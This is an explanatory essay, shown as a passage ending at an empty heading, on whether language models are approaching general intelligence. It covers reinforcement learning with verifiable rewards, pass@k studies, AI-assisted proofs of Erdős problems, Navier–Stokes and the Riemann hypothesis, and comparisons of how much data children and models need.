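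Marcus was impressed by the symbolic notes but doubted how robust the ability was. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had tried Astra before its release. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced three days later that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for switching from a definition of AGI that he helped to write to his list of ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

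People could make a similar complaint about ARC, whose makers have answered each success with a harder test. They say openly that they are measuring the remaining gap between people and AI, which changes as AI improves. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), they had begun work on a fourth version by March and planned a fifth, and would accept that AGI had arrived once they ran out of gaps to test. After Astra, the foundation said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Few people could do well at either, so a fourth version along those lines would abandon ARC's original idea of testing things that almost anyone can learn but machines can't.

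## Whether reasoning training adds abilities or brings out stored ones

Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models that made most of the gains on ARC. In Patel's 2023 dialogue, the Skeptic argued that such training only brings out what a model stored during pretraining, a view researchers call the elicitation hypothesis. If it is right, pretraining sets a limit on a model's abilities, and reinforcement learning will eventually reach it. If reinforcement learning can add new abilities, developers can keep extending a model into any field where a computer can check the answers.

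### How training on checkable answers works

The developer needs a collection of problems and a program that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In coding, it runs tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round of GRPO, a common version, goes like this:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, say eight, and writes out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
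2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average, $\bar r$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, to get the attempt's "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. The software adjusts the weights to make every token in the attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the attempts with a negative one less likely.

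If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1%, about one group in 13 contains a success, and at a rate of one in a million, about one group in 125,000 does.

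So the method can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally, which is the Skeptic's point. Programs that learned Go by playing themselves still went from random moves to superhuman play, because each improvement let them find better moves. But every game of Go has a winner, so those programs always had successes to learn from, while a model attempting a hard proof may fail every time.

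### Base models with 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the elicitation hypothesis by giving base models many more attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on any one try, its expected score on that problem is

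$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of tries, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. So a model that usually fails on a single try may still be able to solve the problem.

Now imagine a test with two problems, each of which the base model solves 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on one of them and lowers it to zero on the other. The average scores are:

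| Tries allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 64 | 47% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and image-based problems, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were well ahead on one try, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In one training run, the success rate on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

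Yue and colleagues found that base models could already solve nearly all the competition problems they could solve after reinforcement learning. On just two problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found them as probable as the base model's own likelier solutions. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. It raised scores at every number of tries, so the smaller model was capable of gaining more ability than reinforcement learning had given it.

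*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, and its average success rate on a single try was already 23.5%.

### Lucky guesses and lost solutions

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may hit on the right answer by chance. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 tries and 64% within 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. On 24 of 25 school problems, and on five of the six AIME problems that they could judge clearly, at least one solution was sound. The curves also crossed in coding, where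 a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing probably explains only a little of the result.

A better objection is that a model can learn something new in training even if its pass@256 falls below the base model's. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that training made some solvable that the base model had failed 256 times. More problems went from solved to unsolved, so the total fell. When the training used only the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the newly solved problems may reflect luck, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

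### Longer training and tasks that start at zero

Yue and colleagues may also have tested models that hadn't trained for long enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a project that trained a model for longer and got it to outperform the base model on letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. But *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after several hundred steps, accuracy became hard to improve on both the training problems and new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that sustained training improved reasoning modestly, but that the model gained much more from learning to present its answers properly.

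The clearest evidence against the strict elicitation hypothesis comes from tasks that the base model can't do. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for an old computer game in which factories sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the factory had to accept every robot whose tape contained a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems, with 128 tries at each.

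Ordinary training made no progress because there was no success to reinforce. So Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, and only later required it to pass them all. For about 450 more steps it almost never succeeded. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole family of problems.

Every possible string of tokens has some probability in the base model, so a defender of elicitation can't show that the ability was already there by pointing out that the right program had a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues themselves accept that random typing would succeed with an astronomical number of tries. If "already in the model" includes solutions that never appear in 12,800 attempts, the elicitation hypothesis rules out little.

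The success depended on suitable intermediate goals, however. Models still solved none of a harder family of factory problems, even with partial credit. Practice on a different family could replace the partial credit if its problems also involved matching patterns of colours, but not if they treated the colours as binary digits, even though the two kinds of practice were about equally difficult. Cai and colleagues instead gave models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the models' ability, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied new ideas, so this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning can find them alone.

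Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question either. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end. Both findings could be true, because a model might learn new ways to organize its work without getting better at noticing its own arithmetic mistakes.

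### What it is worth to turn 1% into 90%

Suppose that training adds no abilities and only raises the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%. If a computer can check the answers, the base model can still solve the problem with a few hundred tries. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that rare solutions are valuable for this reason, and that a model which loses them becomes less useful for search even if it does better on the first try. But if nobody can check the answers, two or three right ones among 256 attempts are of little use. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model already favours the right one. That seems to happen often, since *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this method often matches the best results of trained models.

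Reliability matters even more in long tasks, because errors compound. In a task of 30 steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes about once in 4.5 million attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes about one time in five. The base model therefore couldn't in practice complete the whole task, even though it was well able to do each step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues from this that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making basic steps reliable enough to combine.

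The two sides disagree partly about words. When a model chains familiar steps together, some researchers call it elicitation and others call it a new skill. Either way, the gain can be very large, as it was in the years when the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. Elicitation can't provide a step that the model has no way of taking, so the practical question is how often important tasks need such a step.

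### When written reasoning breaks down

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied what happens when a model has to reason in writing about problems unlike those in its training data. They made all of the training data themselves, whereas "The Illusion of Thinking" tested finished commercial models. Their models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and used two operations on short strings of letters. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

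Zhao and colleagues found that a model was always right on combinations of operations it had practised. They then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. It wrote the correct intermediate step every time but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. Another model practised the two operations in one order and was tested on the reverse order. Its answers were all right but its written steps were all wrong, because it followed the order it had practised and the order doesn't affect the result.

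Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Inserting a stray token into the question often caused errors.

These results show that a model can produce a fluent chain of reasoning by imitating chains in its training data. They are weaker evidence about large models. Training on only two operations, in three of their four possible pairings, does little to teach a model that operations combine freely, whereas large models are trained on enormous numbers of combinations in code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they fine-tuned existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on their strings, but intensive training on a narrow task could teach narrow habits even to a capable model.

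*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model copies worked solutions. The tasks included inserting items into a list and deleting them. Supervised training worked well at the practised sizes but failed badly on larger cases, where reinforcement learning held up better.

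The theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove also doesn't extend their result to other models. Under the theorem, the error on new cases is at most the training error, plus $2B\Delta$, plus a term that shrinks with more data. $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the new cases differ from the training data. If the two sets have nothing in common, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss, so any possible error falls within it. The theorem therefore allows a model to fail on unfamiliar cases but doesn't predict that it will.

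The failures were also easy to fix. The model quickly learned to handle the new kind of case when such cases made up 0.015% of the data in a round of fine-tuning. Developers can often fix a failure with little extra training, but they have to find it first.

### What pretraining must supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled all the training data, but their training included reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

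On problems within the familiar range, reinforcement learning improved first tries but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored almost zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Practice on problems that were far too hard did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues think this explains much of the dispute, because the studies that found no new ability mostly used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining had already covered well.

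They also tested whether skill in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, would carry over to another, such as teachers in a school. If the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the skill did not carry over with reinforcement learning. If it made up 1%, the model learned to solve 20-operation problems there, even when the pretraining examples from that setting were only the simplest problems, with two operations.

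It isn't clear what this threshold means for large models. One percent of the pretraining data was about 100 million tokens, as much text as a thousand books. If the amount of text matters, the web has enough on a great many subjects, but if the share matters, hardly any specialized subject comes close to 1% of a modern corpus.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested whether a model would discover a better method by itself. Their problems used an arithmetic of eleven numbers with scrambled names. Some problems were to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest working forwards, and others were to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest working backwards. They taught some models to work forwards, some to work backwards and some to do either at random. All got about 80% right before reinforcement learning. After it, on longer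 problems, models taught one method never discovered the other and levelled off at about 60% or 50%, while models taught both reached at least 95% by learning when to use each.

With practice, models get better at combining what they know, though not reliably. In experiments by He and colleagues, practising single operations on a list or a tree barely helped with sequences of operations, while practising sequences helped with both. A small trial with software tools gave a similar result. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model practised on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. Its accuracy on chains of three was 69%, against 40% without such practice. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to use more numbers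 than they had practised with and to build expressions of new shapes, but remained weak at some lopsided ones.

*OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues got much better results in coding. Their model learned to simulate bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that pieces of a program fit together more easily than ideas in a proof. In both studies, scores stayed close to zero on most problems that required a new kind of solution, such as recognizing a starting position from which a ball repeats the same path forever.

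### Generalization or wider coverage

Chollet is right that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model already has. But it can do more than make practised answers more likely, since trained models solve longer problems and new combinations that the base model practically never solved. The controlled studies haven't shown reinforcement learning producing a new kind of method without help. Most of those studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a much larger model with far more training may be able to learn methods that these models can't.

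They also provide little evidence about transfer from mathematics and code to fields without such training. Moving from zoo problems to school problems changes the story but not the arithmetic. Getting better at medical diagnosis or negotiation by learning mathematics would require much wider transfer. The rise in ARC-AGI scores might be an example of wider transfer, but only if OpenAI didn't train GPT-6 Astra on similar games.

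A laboratory could test this directly. It would write, say, 200 families of problems that need different methods, check how much of each family appeared in the pretraining data, and set 50 families aside. It would then train copies of one model on 10, 50 or all 150 of the remaining families, giving each copy the same total amount of training. It would measure how well each copy did on the 50 families set aside, and how much further training it needed to master each one.

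If reinforcement learning only widens the range of problems a model can solve, learning a reserved family of problems should take about as much practice after 150 families as after 10, unless it closely resembles one the model has practised. If the training teaches a more general way of solving problems, the practice needed should fall steadily as the model trains on more families, even for reserved families unlike any of the others. That fall would be a gain in intelligence by Chollet's own definition.

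## New mathematics and science as tests beyond the training data

Unsolved mathematical problems come close to the reserved problems that such a test would need. If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have copied the solution from its training data, though it may have found the method there. So it matters whether the model found the answer in a forgotten paper, combined known techniques in a new way, or came up with a new technique. Mathematicians also pose new questions, which some consider the hardest part of the job. If models only interpolate, they should manage combinations close to ones in the literature and fail when a problem needs more.

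### From forgotten papers to famous conjectures

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them that people began using in 2025 to test AI. Some early successes were only literature searches. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the catalogue. Bloom replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. In January 2026 Storyboard18 reported that models had made some progress autonomously and had helped in other cases by finding earlier work.

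Many of the real solutions were also modest. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The interpolation reading predicts this sort of success.

In May 2026, by contrast, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Another mathematician, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, credited AI with "original ingenious ideas".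 Bloom counts the solutions to this and two other famous Erdős problems as a watershed. The unit distance proof did rely on a deep theorem that was already known, so at least part of its novelty was in applying that theorem to this problem.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Such announcements don't reveal how often models fail. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

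Epoch AI's older benchmark, FrontierMath, can't substitute, because its problems have known answers and models can now solve nearly all of them. The current version of its hardest tier, Tier 4, has 43 problems, and according to systems-analysis.ru only two of them are public. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier in September 2026, and Epoch declared it saturated.

Epoch asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of his 652 unsolved problems. He picked 68 conjectures that would each be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human guidance. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

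Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that AI breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon". The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job in itself. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

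The oldest problem that Astra solved dates from 1931. It concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of $n$ whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different sum. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different sums from 0 to 15. Their largest number is half of $2^n$. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 does slightly better, because its largest number is 7, or 44% of $2^4$. For larger sets, mathematicians had got the figure down to about 22%. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed percentage above zero. Astra disproved this by showing that it can get as close to zero as you like if $n$ is large enough.

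Astra's proof used linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices with special properties. While trying to understand it, Bloom found he could restate the argument more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. The tools were familiar, but in 95 years nobody had used them to solve this problem.

In another problem, about colouring infinite graphs, Astra showed that a kind of graph Erdős and two colleagues had suspected to exist does not. It succeeded in all six attempts, using what Adamczewski and Bloom consider three distinct arguments, so it is unlikely that Astra was retrieving one stored template. The problem may also have been easier than it looked, since one argument is elementary and one attempt cost only $47. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods.

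### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether smooth solutions always exist. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they don't always exist. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in finite time when a smooth outside force pushes it. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of those tokens at $6 million to $10 million.

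OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem is a poor test of interpolation, because people were already close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI tools. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, but The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't judge how much of the method was new without knowing what the model had learned from.

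A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Pachocki had linked this series of answers to a lower pretraining loss.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to $X$ doesn't grow much faster than $\sqrt X$.

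Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an especially direct one. To limit the number of points $N$ that satisfy some equation, he built a polynomial of degree $D$ that equals zero at each of them $m$ times over. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so

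$$N m \le D, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

To check that a zero repeats, you take derivatives. Nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge calls his argument a descendant of Stepanov's. The argument replaces the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. For instance, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt X$. His timeline covers 41 days, starting with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

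This division of credit is based on an Anthropic employee's own account. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof itself is better established. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard mathematics library, and several separately written programs checked the logic.

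### Proofs that people don't yet understand

Expert understanding lags well behind formal proof:

| Result | Formal proof | Expert checking | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | Yes | Bloom has sketched the ideas, but experts have yet to digest them | Informal summaries |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Yes | Experts believed it correct in September, and groups were still working through it in mid-October | 166 pages that experts found very hard to read |
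| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Incomplete, since the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate | None from outside the team by 22 November | A 79-page paper |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Many have one | OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors | Posted by OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, but nobody fully understands it | None in a journal by 2 December |

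International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute's president told the BBC the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge should receive the Riemann prize. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford who thinks the proof is almost certainly right, said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Alpöge admits that the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Until someone simplifies the proof, nobody can say how much of it comes from a new idea and how much from an enormous amount of routine work.

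### Whether recombination is a limit

Mathematics suits language models unusually well because the literature is vast and a computer can check the answers, which helps both in training models and in discarding their mistakes. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, a program that checks proofs. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic used Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography, spending about $100,000 on tokens, according to Willison. Such discoveries are worrying, but a computer can often test whether a cryptographic attack works, so they aren't much evidence about fields where checking is slow.

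Easy checking doesn't explain how a model finds a proof, though the sceptics are right that success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in biology. Suppose a proof depends on 12 choices, each with ten plausible options. That makes a trillion combinations, several times the number of tokens OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes. The agents could shorten the search by proving smaller statements, called lemmas, one at a time. They would still have to think of the right lemmas, which Litt says is often much harder in his own work than proving them.

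Chollet's view can account for much of this. A model that proposes steps for Lean to accept or reject fits his idea of a program search guided by a neural network's guesses. But on this account, interpolation describes only the guesses and no longer limits what the whole system can discover.

People recombine known ideas too. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, describes a range from reproducing a solution in the literature to combining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. If every such combination counts as interpolation, so does much of published mathematics.

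There is much less evidence that models can pose important new questions. Erdős supplied the problems in Epoch's test, Clay supplied Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge chose the approach that Claude followed. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI paper may have built new theory instead of answering an existing question, but mathematicians dispute whether it should have cited earlier work. Solving a problem can involve choosing a lemma, which is like posing a small question, so the two abilities may not be entirely separate.

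Of all these results, the Riemann proof is the hardest to explain as interpolation. Number theorists had known for decades what Stepanov's argument lacked, so they had not overlooked the problem. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. If Claude helped to find such a connection, critics who call this interpolation between the two areas must also count some of the most creative work mathematicians do as interpolation. Because Alpöge guided Claude, it is uncertain how much of the credit Claude deserves. Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture is a smaller result but a cleaner test, because the model worked without human guidance and Bloom has already worked through the argument.

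## How much data people and language models need

The models that now solve open problems in mathematics have trained on far more text than any mathematician could read in a lifetime. A child masters a language from perhaps 100 million words, while a large model trains on trillions. Critics conclude that models learn in a poorer way than people do and so can't be close to general intelligence.

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, supports this argument with a parent's estimate of how many words a child hears. A child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a rate the essay calls "ludicrously high", would have heard 105 million words by the age of four. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel's Skeptic says models have already trained on as much data as a person would take in over 20,000 years. If that isn't enough, he argues, two billion years' worth may not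 be either, just as no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the moon.

### Counting the words

The figures are roughly right. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts a child's input at 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. Even an avid reader has probably taken in no more than about 300 million words by the age of 20. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times the 100 million words in the argument. The ratio for Chinchilla is about 10,000. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimates the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

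But the child and the model don't learn the same things. Llama also learned programming, tax law, organic chemistry and several languages. Patel's Believer adds that much of a model's training text is "irrelevant e-commerce junk", so the ratio partly reflects what developers train their models on. A fairer comparison would train a model on only as many words as a child hears and test it on what children learn.

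### Models raised on a child's ration

Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. One of the main tests is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly altered, ungrammatical version, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and people score roughly 90%.

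Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared the best models from several rounds and from related studies. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next token and to fill in missing ones, scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on 100 million words do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So a model can learn most everyday grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and large models must mainly learn other things from the trillions of extra words they train on.

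Small models have more trouble with rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is laughing can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first. Children learn to look for the verb of the main clause. Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance on questions of this kind, and that increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five. By then they have heard about 50 million words, according to an estimate that Bazin and colleagues cite, or 10 to 35 million at the yearly rates above. The small models also score below people and the large Llama on GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tests.

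GPT-BERT had advantages that children don't. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. The rules at the time also allowed any number of passes through the text, whereas a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organizers limited training in the larger contest to a billion words in total, counting repeats. The best new entry in that contest averaged 39.0 across all the tests, against 43.5 for GPT-BERT retrained under the limit. In the 10-million-word contest, new entries did improve on GPT-BERT.

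The 2026 round added a contest covering English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best BLiMP score in any of these languages in early May was 80.75%, by an English model in the 100-million-word contest. The deadline in the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026), was a couple of months later, so that score isn't final.

### What else a child takes in

Yann LeCun has argued for years that comparing word counts is misleading, because children also see, touch and take part in conversations. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of his estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, the child has taken in about 1,000 terabytes, which LeCun put at 50 times the training text of the biggest models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more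 of the world than ChatGPT* gives a newer version, in which the child's visual input and all the text on the internet each come to about 100 terabytes.

The newer figure is more believable. Other estimates are that the optic nerve carries 1 to 10 megabits a second, or 7 to 70 terabytes in four years. Llama's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes. Measured in bytes, the child and the model receive about the same amount of data, so the hundred-thousandfold gap disappears.

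However, bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those terabytes are redundant. LeCun considers this redundancy useful because it gives a learner something to predict. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be the main reason people need so few words, though it may make learning easier.

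Attempts to give models a more childlike experience have had mixed results. Scientific American describes a model trained on 61 hours of video stills and speech recorded by a camera on a child's head. It matched many words to the right pictures and came close to two models trained on far more language. This is impressive given that 61 hours is less than half a percent of a four-year-old's waking life, but matching words to pictures is a small part of knowing a language. In the BabyLM contest that combined text with images, no entry beat the organizers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also scored below the organizers' models. Another BabyLM contest in 2025 let small models learn from a larger model's feedback, a rough substitute for a parent, and its entries generally scored below models trained on text alone.

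The simple language that adults use with children doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. If this kind of speech helps children, they must get something from it that these models don't.

### Evolution as earlier training

Defenders of language models often say that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already done hundreds of millions of years of training. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, and only what comes after it corresponds to childhood.

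The genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each holds two bits. That comes to about 775 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 20 times as much. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. Evolution can't have set the connections one by one, the way pretraining sets a model's weights. It must have passed on something more compact, such as the layout of the brain, rules for how connections change, and a tendency to attend to faces and voices.

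That could still help a great deal. The Believer points out that the basic structure of a language model takes only a few hundred lines of code, so 775 megabytes leaves plenty of room for a better design. The size of the genome also doesn't measure how much trial and error evolution needed to produce it. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) describes a BabyLM entry that trains a model on structured data before any language, to imitate such a head start.

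Evolution helps to explain why children learn quickly, but if we inherited mainly a good way of learning, the critics are right that the models lack one. The Believer is more hopeful, because the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain of its size, so evolution may have got from apes to people largely by scaling up. If so, bigger models might come to need less data too.

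### Getting more from the same text

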